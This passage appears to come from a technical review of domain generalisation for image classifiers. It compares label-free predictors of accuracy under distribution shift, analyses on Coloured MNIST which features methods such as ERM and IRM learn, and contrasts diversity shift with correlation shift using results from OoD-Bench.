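Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, used a similar pair of Gaussian classes to test an alarm for falling accuracy. They either slid the inputs along the class boundary, which is harmless, or rotated the true boundary, which lowers accuracy, and they made the two changes the same size. They also tested alarms on real data, including one based on MMD. Seven of their 14 shifts reduced accuracy by less than 5 points or raised it, but the MMD alarm went off almost every time on five of those seven. In one of the five, a dataset about people's incomes, the classifier was 9.4 points more accurate on the new data than on the old.

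### When distance predicts accuracy well

Other researchers have found that distance predicts accuracy well. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset without labels, a task they named AutoEval. For photographs, they used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 12 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They created 1,600 test sets by cutting out the objects, pasting them onto new backgrounds and applying three transformations chosen at random from six, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The rank correlation between the Fréchet distance and accuracy was about −0.91, both for these photographs and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits.

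They then fitted a straight line to the artificial test sets and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. They compared the line with a small neural network that took the Fréchet distance, the average feature vector and a summary of the covariances as input.

| Test dataset | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL (photographs) | 86.13% | 83.87% | 87.76% |
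| Caltech (photographs) | 93.40% | 79.77% | 89.39% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.83% | 83.19% | 91.82% |
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46% | 26.28% | 27.52% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08% | 50.14% | 64.11% |

The accuracy estimated from distance was close for PASCAL and SVHN but about 14 points too low for Caltech and USPS. Deng and Zheng attribute the Caltech error to its plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which make the pictures easy to classify but also very unlike the cluttered scenes in COCO. Caltech is therefore far from the training data in a direction that doesn't lower accuracy. The network's estimate for Caltech was only 4 points too low. Its inputs included the position of the new data as well as the distance to them, and the geometric example suggests that distance alone lacks this information about position.

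In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) make the strongest case that accuracy depends on distance from the training data. They used an image generator to produce new pictures resembling CIFAR-10, and varied in three ways the region of the generator's input space they sampled from. They measured distance as the average from each test image to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Accuracy fell mostly linearly with that distance, at a rate that depended on the model and was lower for models trained on randomly altered copies of the images. They found this surprising, because two pictures of the same object can have very different pixels and a robust classifier should still recognise the object.

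These results can be reconciled if distance predicts accuracy when the test sets all differ from the training data in a similar way. In the geometric example, if the classes always move towards each other, by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 units, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 93.3%, 84.1%, 69.1% and 50%. Stronger corruption may well bring classes closer together in this way. When Xie and colleagues plotted the features of images with altered contrast, the clusters for different classes became harder to tell apart as the corruption got stronger.

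The relation between distance and lost accuracy seems to carry over from one type of image corruption to another, but much less well from corrupted photographs to new pictures. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) studied 12 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted a line relating distance to lost accuracy on one group of corruptions, consisting of noise, weather effects and digital distortions. They then applied it to another group, mostly blurs. Predictions from the Fréchet distance were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. On six datasets of newly collected pictures, including sketches, video frames and artistic renditions, the average error was 11.3 points.

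### Confidence and the separation of classes

Guillory and colleagues got better predictions for the new pictures from the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top answer. Average confidence alone is a poor estimate of accuracy because networks are usually overconfident. They therefore took the *difference of confidences* (DoC) between a base dataset $B$, which resembles the training data, and a new dataset $T$:

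$$\text{DoC}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\max_k p_k(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\max_k p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on familiar data, and 80% average confidence on new data. The DoC is 15 points, so the simplest prediction is that accuracy will also fall by 15 points, to 75%. If the model is equally overconfident on both datasets, the overconfidence cancels out. Guillory and colleagues also fitted a line to convert DoC into lost accuracy, as they had done for distance. The average error of the fitted predictions was 3.9 points on the held-out corruptions, about the same as with the Fréchet distance. On the new pictures it was 5.0 points, lower than with the Fréchet distance.

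The Fréchet distance did better than DoC when the lines were fitted on the new pictures and used to predict accuracy on the corruptions. Its average errors on the two groups were 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for DoC. For two kinds of blur, DoC was even worse than plain average confidence.

Xie and colleagues proposed a measure called the *dispersion score*, which is high when the classes are far apart in the representation. It needs neither training data nor labels. The first step is to sort the test images by the class that the model predicts for them. For each predicted class $j$, with $m_j$ images, one computes the average feature vector $\tilde\mu_j$ and its squared distance from the average of all the images, $\bar\mu$. With $K$ classes, the score is

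$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j\,\|\bar\mu-\tilde\mu_j\|^2}{K-1}$$

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, a linear fit on the dispersion score explained 98.7% of the variance in error, compared with 85.8% for the Fréchet distance and 93.5% for average confidence. The tightness of each cluster was largely irrelevant.

We can compute both quantities for the geometric example. The table assumes that the model's probabilities are correct for the training data, so average confidence starts at 97.7%. The last column shows the average squared distance used in the dispersion score, before taking the logarithm. This distance starts at 4.07.

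| How the classes move | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parallel to the boundary | 0 | 0 | 4.07 |
| Both to the right | −22.7 points | −4.2 points | 2.61 |
| Towards each other | −47.7 points | −10.6 points | 0.64 |
| Apart | +2.3 points | +2.3 points | 16.0 |

Both measures rank the four domains correctly, although all four are the same Wasserstein distance from the training data. Confidence falls much less than accuracy, so it helps to fit a line first.

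Confidence and dispersion would both fail to predict accuracy if the classes traded places. If each class moves 4 units across the boundary, accuracy drops to 2.3%, but both measures are exactly what they were at the start. Something similar happens with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the model. Xie and colleagues found that such alterations move images into the wrong clusters and push the clusters further apart. On those images, the dispersion score predicted accuracy worst of the five label-free measures they compared.

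A milder problem arises with new varieties of a familiar class, such as a dog breed missing from the training data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared new varieties with corruptions that reduced accuracy by the same amount. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points under the corruptions but only 9.9 points for the new varieties. A straight-line rule for predicting accuracy loss from confidence loss, fitted to the corruptions, would therefore predict less than 60% of the accuracy lost on the new varieties.

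### Prediction on natural domains

Researchers have often tested predictors of error on corrupted photographs, which are easy to produce in large numbers. The predictors do less well on domain generalisation datasets. On PACS, Xie and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance accounted for 55% of the variance in error, averaged over three networks, and average confidence for 44%, though the dispersion score still accounted for 86%. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from three sources, the Fréchet distance accounted for at most 14% for any of the networks.

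*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering ten predictors, 29 test datasets and 1,444 trained models. It addresses a slightly different question, keeping the test data fixed and testing whether a predictor ranks many models correctly, which is closer to the problem of choosing between DG methods. It does not include the Fréchet distance. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy for DoC and the dispersion score, and how many of the ten predictors have a correlation above 0.7.

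| Test data | What changes | DoC | Dispersion score | Predictors above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.884 | 0.903 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.742 | 0.802 | 9 |
| PACS | Style | 0.657 | 0.772 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 0.465 | 0.541 | 5 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 0.142 | 0.145 | 1 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 0.282 | 0.438 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.506 | 0.747 | 2 |

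Yu and colleagues conclude that current predictors do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural changes, but there are exceptions to both. Nine of the ten predictors work on the natural changes in NICO++, perhaps because changing the background leaves the relation between the object and its label intact. Only four exceed 0.7 on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, and only two do so on a smaller related dataset, for which Yu and colleagues used just the strongest corruptions.

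A predictor that works well on corruptions overall can still work better on some than on others. *STAMP* (2026) introduces a predictor that needs no data from the new domain and tests it on ImageNet-C with 27 models. The rank correlation ranged from 0.756 for contrast changes to 0.929 for brightness changes.

One of the most reliable predictors in ODP-Bench is how often separately trained models give the same answer. Its correlation was 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.909 on PACS and 0.777 on VLCS, where no other predictor reached 0.7. But it was only 0.422 on TerraIncognita. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, it was −0.637, so anyone who used it to choose a model there would have tended to pick one of the worse ones.

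## Coloured digits: how the ranking of methods reverses at equal distance

In the geometric example, two classifiers swapped ranks because their boundaries ran in different directions. DG methods also differ in the features they learn. Coloured MNIST, a dataset Arjovsky and colleagues created to test IRM, has only two useful features, the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour, and the researchers set how reliable each one is. We can therefore calculate which feature each method should rely on and how accurate a classifier using that feature will be in any new domain.

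### How the dataset works

The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues label each MNIST image as low or high, then flip a random quarter of the labels. They colour each digit red or green according to its final label, then swap the colours of some images, in a proportion that differs between domains. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

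| | First training domain | Second training domain | Both pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

The flipped labels make shape less reliable than colour during training. Without them, shape alone would predict every label. In the test domain the colours are mostly reversed, so a model that relies on them is wrong nine times out of ten.

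*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) tests thirteen methods on a version of this design that keeps the same share of flipped labels but replaces colour with a bright patch in the corner of the image.

### What each method learns in the ideal case

Suppose the data are unlimited and the network recognises shapes perfectly. The colour rule predicts the label associated with a digit's colour, and the shape rule predicts the label associated with its shape.

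**ERM** learns the colour rule, which has a training accuracy of 85%, against 75% for the shape rule. Colour and shape conflict in about a third of the pooled images. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. Colour is therefore right in 65% of the conflicts, so the most accurate model always follows it.

**GroupDRO** also learns the colour rule. It minimises only the loss on the worse training domain, where colour is still right 80% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the training losses. Colour is at least 80% reliable under any weighting of these two domains.

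**Domain-adversarial training** can keep colour too. If both labels are equally common, half the digits are red in each training domain, no matter how often colour and label agree. A representation that contains only colour then has the same distribution in both domains, so the second network can only guess which domain an image came from.

The outcome changes if the method matches features separately within each label, as CDANN does. Among images with the same label, 90% have the matching colour in one domain and 80% in the other, so the method must discard colour. It can keep shape, which matches the label 75% of the time in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this works only because the two domains contain the same mix of digits. If one domain had many more sevens, the shapes within each label would differ too.

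**IRM** favours shape because no single final layer is best for colour in both training domains. A prediction based on colour should have 90% confidence in one domain and 80% in the other, while one based on shape should have 75% confidence in both.

The penalty itself is easy to compute if we code the labels and features as +1 and −1 and use half the squared error as the loss. For a model that outputs $a$ times a feature $x$ that agrees with the label a fraction $c$ of the time, the gradient in the penalty is

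$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\,a\,x-y)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1}=a^2-a(2c-1)$$

The best value of $a$ for colour in the pooled data is 0.7. The gradient is then −0.07 in the first domain and +0.07 in the second, so IRM penalises the model in both. For shape, the best value is 0.5 and the gradient is zero in both domains. With a large enough penalty weight, IRM therefore selects shape, despite the higher accuracy of colour.

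**VREx** also favours shape if its penalty weight $\beta$ is large. The colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20%, with a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both domains, so its variance is zero. If we treat error rates as losses, the objective is $0.30+0.0025\beta$ for colour and 0.50 for shape, so shape has the lower objective only when $\beta$ is above 80. With $\beta=1$, the value Mehra and colleagues used in 2022, VREx would learn colour, as ERM does.

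### Three test domains at the same distance

The total variation distance is the smallest share of examples that one has to replace to turn one distribution into another:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-Q(x,y)\big|$$

The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and here it covers images and labels jointly. Colour and label agree in 85% of the pooled training data, from which we can construct three unseen domains. In the first, we correct every mismatched colour, so agreement rises to 100%. In the second, we switch the colour of some correctly coloured digits, so agreement falls to 70%. In the third, we paint a random 15% of the digits blue, a colour absent from training. Each domain alters 15% of the images and is 0.15 from the training data.

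| Unseen domain | Distance | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time | 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label 70% of the time | 0.15 | 70% | 75% |
| 15% of digits are blue | 0.15 | about 80% | 75% |

In the blue domain, 85% of the digits are red or green, and the colour rule is right for 85% of those. It is right for half of the rest by chance, so its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 79.75%. The shape rule has the same accuracy in every domain because the shapes don't change.

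The colour rule's accuracy varies by 30 points among domains at the same distance. It beats the shape rule by 25 points in the first domain, loses by 5 in the second and wins by about 5 in the third. The ranking depends only on which feature each rule uses and what happens to that feature in each domain, whereas chance may have played a part in the changes of ranking between WM and G2DM on PACS.

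The colour rule averages 85% over the first two domains, and the shape rule averages 75%. Someone who saw only these averages would choose colour, though it is slightly less accurate than shape in one of the two domains. That shortfall grows if agreement keeps falling. At 10% agreement, as in the original test domain, the colour rule scores 10% and the shape rule still scores 75%. Over all three domains, colour averages 60% and shape 75%.

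The three domains are equally far from the training data only because the distance includes labels. In the images alone, the first two domains differ from the training data only in how often shape and colour agree. They agree 67.5% of the time in the pool, 75% in the first domain and 60% in the second. Each of these domains is therefore 0.075 from the pool, while the blue domain is still 0.15 away. Measured on images alone, the blue domain is twice as far away as the 70% domain, yet the colour rule is more accurate on the blue domain.

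The reversal between the first two domains does not depend on using total variation. Mehra and colleagues' Wasserstein distance also takes labels into account, matching examples only within their own class. If the representation has colour as one coordinate, reaching either domain means moving 15% of the examples across the same gap between red and green, so the two are again equally far from the training data. The third domain's distance would depend on where the network places blue. If the representation contains only shape, all three domains are at distance zero.

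### What happened with trained networks

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training domains and tested them on the domain with reversed colours. They report averages over ten runs.

| | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Shape rule, in theory | 75% | 75% |

ERM is 17 points more accurate than IRM on the training domains but 50 points less accurate on the test domain. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on average in training, and ERM scores slightly above that, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels.

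The comparison favoured IRM, though. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily but IRM's partly by accuracy on the test domain. When Kamath and colleagues instead ran both methods 100 times with random settings and training splits, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But a model chosen by its training objective alone would have done notably worse on the test domain than one that always outputs zero.

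Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much the choice of settings affects accuracy. They held out each of the three domains in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and selected among the resulting models in three ways. The first used validation images from the training domains. The second held out one training domain at a time. The third used validation images from the test domain itself, which is not normally allowed in DG. The columns give the accuracy on each held-out domain, identified by how often colour agrees with the label in that domain.

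| Selection and method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains: ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training domains: IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Held-out training domain: ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Held-out training domain: IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Test domain: ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Test domain: IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

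With the first selection method, both averages are close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, because each combines two good results with one very poor one. When the 90% domain is held out, the training data consist of the 80% and 10% domains, where colour agrees with the label only 45% of the time overall. Colour is then nearly useless for predicting the label, so even ERM learns shape. The same happens when the 80% domain is held out. Only the 10% column tests whether a method can ignore colour when it was useful in both training domains.

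IRM fails that test under the first selection method because a model that uses colour scores about 85% on the validation images, while one that uses shape scores at most 75%. Even if one of the 20 settings produces a model that ignores colour, the selection method rejects it.

Holding out a training domain is worse still, probably because it leaves only one domain to train on. Suppose the final test is on the 90% domain. A model trained on the 80% domain learns to rely on colour and scores 10% on the 10% domain, while one trained on the 10% domain learns the reversed colours and scores 20% on the 80% domain. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so this selection method favours settings that prevent learning. With a single training domain, IRM also cannot detect that the link between colour and label varies.

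*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists similar figures for selection by held-out domains. ERM and GroupDRO scored about 50% on the first two domains and 10% on the third. IRM scored 23.1% on the third, but with an uncertainty of 10.7 points.

When test-domain images guide the selection, the ranking on the reversed domain largely follows the ideal case. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, IRM leads with 65.2%, while GroupDRO scores 37.4%, ERM 30.0% and DANN 29.3%. CDANN, which should remove colour in theory, scores 40.5%, far below 75%. The theory therefore correctly predicts that CDANN does better than DANN, but not the size of the difference.

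Accuracy on the training domains poorly predicts accuracy on the reversed domain, even among models trained with the same method. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) compares many saved versions of models trained with its own method. Those with an average loss of about 0.35 to 0.42 on the training domains often had a loss of only 0.22 to 0.30 on the reversed domain. Models with the same training loss also differed widely in their loss on the reversed domain.

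### Where the invariance penalty goes wrong

Better selection would not solve every problem with IRM. Its practical penalty checks only whether multiplying all of a model's outputs by the same number would lower the loss in some training domain, which is a weaker test than checking for invariance. Kamath and colleagues found a case in which a model passes this test while relying on colour even more than a model trained with ERM does.

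In their example, the label is +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The table shows how strongly each model predicts the label that matches the shape, followed by the model's loss in the training domains and in a test domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Model | Output when colour agrees with shape | Output when they conflict | Loss at 80% | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
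|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty, $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour and has the same loss everywhere. The practical version has the highest loss of the three in the test domain, but its penalty is still zero there because two mistakes cancel out. When colour and shape agree in that domain, both are right as often as both are wrong, so an output of 0.96 is far too confident. When they conflict, shape is right 81 times out of 82, so an output of 0.29 is far too cautious. Scaling all outputs up or down would reduce one mistake and worsen the other.

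Adding more training domains of the same kind does not help. Kamath and colleagues show that the method picks the same model however many domains are added, as long as colour agreement is above 72% in each. The failure affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because all three models follow shape whenever shape and colour conflict, and so are right 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. IRM fell behind ERM more clearly with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

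Random variation in the data causes another problem for IRM. Kamath and colleagues found that IRM learns shape, as intended, from three training domains in which shape agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time. To imitate a finite sample, they then changed these figures to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and made similarly small changes for colour. No useful feature was now exactly invariant, and strictly enforcing the penalty produced a model that always outputs zero.

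An independent program, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave the same outcome in practice. After much trial and error with the settings, test accuracy exceeded 60%, close to the original result, but training could be unstable across random seeds. The most common failure came from too heavy a penalty, which made the network give the same output for every image and kept accuracy at 50%. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM never beat ERM on another version of coloured digits, even with Arjovsky and colleagues' own code, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

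A more general criticism is that IRM can fail when there are too few training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with some invariant features and $d$ spurious ones, all Gaussian. The spurious features relate to the label differently in each domain. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, exact IRM finds the invariant ones when there are more than $d$ training domains. With $d$ or fewer, a model can usually combine the spurious features so that the same final layer is best in every training domain. Such a model satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the truly invariant model, so IRM selects it.

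Coloured MNIST is a favourable case for IRM because it has two training domains and only one spurious feature. A leave-one-domain-out test on PACS has three training domains, but drawings and photographs probably differ in far more than three features, such as texture, outline, shading and background. IRM's success on coloured digits is therefore weak evidence that it will work on PACS.

If the inputs are a nonlinear mixture, even many training domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only invariant features in a region near the training domains and all the features everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie in that region, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a distant test domain, almost every example lies outside the region, where the model predicts exactly as ERM would. If the spurious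 correlations are strong enough and reverse in the test domain, the model is wrong more than 90% of the time. The same argument applies to VREx. It proves that such a model exists and would score well on the training objective, but not that ordinary training would find it.

### When every available domain favours colour

Even a method that learns shape can look worse than ERM if the available domains resemble one another. Suppose we have three domains, with colour agreement of 80%, 85% and 90%. Whichever one we hold out, colour is the better feature in the other two, so ERM learns it and scores 80%, 85% or 90%. A perfect version of IRM, which relies on shape, scores 75% each time. The leave-one-domain-out average is therefore 85% for ERM and 75% for IRM. But if agreement can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the colour rule's worst accuracy is zero, while the shape rule's is still 75%.

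Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, found this pattern in trained networks. They chose three domains of Coloured MNIST, held out each in turn, and selected the models with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. ERM beat IRM on every held-out domain, but IRM had consistently higher worst-case accuracy over all the domains that the dataset's design allows. Neither the average accuracy nor the accuracy on each held-out domain revealed ERM's lower worst-case accuracy.

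The choice of test domain can also mislead researchers when they set the penalty weight. Ye and colleagues trained IRM and VREx on domains with 100% and 90% colour agreement, using five weights from 0 to 1,000 and 500 runs for each. Worst-case accuracy rose with the penalty. Accuracy on a test domain with 80% agreement fell, as expected where colour is still the better feature. On a domain with 70% agreement, a weight of 50 gave both methods their highest accuracy, but the resulting models had worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

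ERM can still be the better choice if all future domains have colour agreement above 75%, because a model that uses colour is more accurate on them. Accuracy on the held-out domains is a good guide to accuracy on similar domains, so its relevance depends on where the model will be used. Ye and colleagues argue that specialised methods unsurprisingly fail to beat ERM on VLCS and PACS, because those tests require high accuracy on only a few domains. But it is unclear how far the comparison with coloured digits holds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, of the seven datasets they used, only Coloured MNIST changes the relation between image and label. In the others, the images look different across domains, but the same kind of object keeps the same label.

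Ye and colleagues propose to supplement test accuracy with a measure of how evenly a model treats its training domains. It uses the influence function, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if some of the data counted slightly more. With the rest of the network fixed, they calculate how the weights $\gamma$ of its top part would shift if domain $e$ received a little extra weight:

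$$I_e=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\gamma R_e,\qquad V=\ln\big\|\mathrm{Cov}_e(I_e)\big\|_2$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to $\gamma$, and the norm is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If a model uses only shape, extra weight on any training domain has about the same effect, and $V$ is low. If it uses colour, the 90% domain pushes the model's weights towards more reliance on colour and the 80% domain pushes them towards less, so $V$ is high. To decide what counts as low, Ye and colleagues recompute the measure after randomly shuffling all the examples among the domains.

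On coloured digits, the correlation between $V$ and worst-case accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.98, depending on the method and the training domains. These correlations compare different penalty weights within one method, which is easier than comparing methods. On VLCS, with one domain left out of training, $V$ was well above its shuffled value for GroupDRO but not for ERM. GroupDRO was also less accurate on its worst domain (60.2%, compared with 62.8% for ERM), as $V$ would suggest, though the difference was small.

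$V$ can detect only features whose reliability varies between training domains. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in every training domain, a model that relied on it would have a low $V$ and high accuracy on each held-out domain, but would still fail once the colours reversed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider it unrealistic to expect a model to avoid such features. IRM and VREx could not detect them either, since their penalties also depend on differences between the training domains.

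## Two kinds of shift and the methods that suit each

Coloured MNIST and PACS change different things. In Coloured MNIST, the unseen domain has the same colours as the training data, but they relate to the label differently. In PACS, the unseen domain has a drawing style that the training data lack. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured the two kinds of change separately and compared 16 methods on datasets of each kind. (Nanyang Ye, the first author, is not the Ye of the influence-function paper.)

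### Two measures instead of one distance

Ye and colleagues assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere. The measures concern the remaining features, $z$, such as colour or background, which have density $p(z)$ in the training data and $q(z)$ in the unseen domain. Let $\mathcal S$ be the features that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal T$ those that occur in both. Then

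$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz$$

The first quantity is the diversity shift and the second is the correlation shift. Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain.

We can calculate both for the three unseen domains of coloured digits from the previous section, taking colour as $z$.

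| Unseen domain | Total variation distance | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Accuracy of colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Colour agrees with the label 70% of the time | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 70% |
| 15% of digits are blue | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | about 80% |

The blue domain has a diversity shift of only 0.075 because neither measure counts the drop in red and green digits as blue ones replace them.

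If the shared features are equally common in both domains, the total variation distance between the two domains' joint distributions of $z$ and $y$ is exactly $D_{\text{div}}+D_{\text{cor}}$. A feature found in only one domain adds half its probability to the distance, while a shared feature adds to it only if its relation to the label changes between domains. A total of 0.15 could therefore be all diversity shift, all correlation shift or any mixture of the two.

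The two measures still leave out the direction of the change, because the formula for correlation shift uses absolute differences. The first two domains in the table have identical values, yet the colour rule's accuracy differs by 30 points between them.

Standard distances can barely change under correlation shift. Ye and colleagues set the link between colour and label to 0.1 in a single training domain and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the test domain. The estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, but the Wasserstein distance only fell from 0.08 to 0.06 and MMD from 0.01 to 0. When they instead made the test digits blue, the Wasserstein distance rose to 0.29 and MMD to 1.00. The small changes in the first test make sense if the distances were between images without labels, because reversing the colours changes which shapes are red but not the shapes themselves or the number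 of red digits.

### Estimating the two shifts

For real photographs, nobody has a list of the features $z$, so Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts in four steps:

1. Train a network to tell whether an image comes from the training data or the unseen domain. The network reduces the image to eight features, then predicts the domain from these and the image's label. Each class appears equally often.
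2. Estimate the density of the features in each domain with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Draw 10,000 feature vectors from the pooled density. A vector counts towards diversity shift if its density in either domain is practically zero (below $10^{-12}$), and towards correlation shift if both densities are above $5\times10^{-4}$. Vectors that meet neither condition count towards neither shift.
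4. Approximate the two integrals by averaging over these vectors, dividing each term by the pooled density.

The procedure needs labelled images from the unseen domain, so it can describe a benchmark but cannot guide someone who has only training data.

Ye and colleagues estimate a diversity shift of 0.92 for TerraIncognita, 0.81 for PACS and 0.17 for OfficeHome, and a correlation shift of 0.00 for all three. Coloured MNIST has a correlation shift of 0.55. Two photograph datasets also have more correlation shift than diversity shift. A version of CelebA, in which celebrities' hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, has a correlation shift of 0.29. NICO has a correlation shift of 0.24. Its training animals are mostly in forests or on grass and its test animals are mostly on snow or beaches, while the reverse is true of its vehicles.

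The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, is 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80. The maximum possible value is 1, so the estimate gives almost no information about the size of the shift. If two domains share almost no features, $\mathcal T$ is nearly empty and the correlation shift is close to zero whatever the labels are. The correlation shift of 0.00 for PACS therefore does not show that its features have the same relationship to the labels across domains.

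### Which methods beat ERM

Ye and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method on each dataset and repeated the search three times. The table shows the accuracies of ERM and six of the other 15 methods on the datasets with mostly diversity shift. The method called MMD uses that distance to match the features of the training domains. RSC hides the most predictive features during training so that the network learns others too.

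| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Camelyon17 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 70.5 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 70.3 | −1 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | 69.6 | −2 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 68.9 | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 70.0 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | 69.7 | +2 |
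| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | +2 |

The average accuracies of ERM, IRM, DANN and GroupDRO are within 1.6 points of each other, but their accuracies on TerraIncognita differ by up to 5.8 points. Of these four methods, ERM is the best on TerraIncognita and the worst on Camelyon17, and GroupDRO is the reverse. GroupDRO's deficit on TerraIncognita is about four standard errors. Its lead on Camelyon17 is only half a point, or about two standard errors, so the evidence that the ranking reverses is weaker than the evidence that GroupDRO does badly on TerraIncognita.

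The next table covers the datasets with mostly correlation shift. The averages follow from the three columns. (The paper prints slightly lower ones for DANN and RSC.)

| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 0 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 0 |
| DANN | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | 60.0 | −3 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | 63.7 | +1 |
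| VREx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | 71.7 | +1 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 | −1 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | 62.9 | −1 |

A method's score goes up by one point for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and down by one point for each where it is below by more than that. By this score, RSC, MMD and SagNet beat ERM only under diversity shift, and VREx and GroupDRO beat it only under correlation shift. No method beats ERM under both.

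However, the score doesn't reflect the size of each difference. MMD scores +2 in the first group because of three gains of at most half a point, but its accuracy is 4.3 points below ERM's on TerraIncognita and lower on average. GroupDRO's +1 in the second group comes from an accuracy of 32.5% on Coloured MNIST, where guessing would give 50%.

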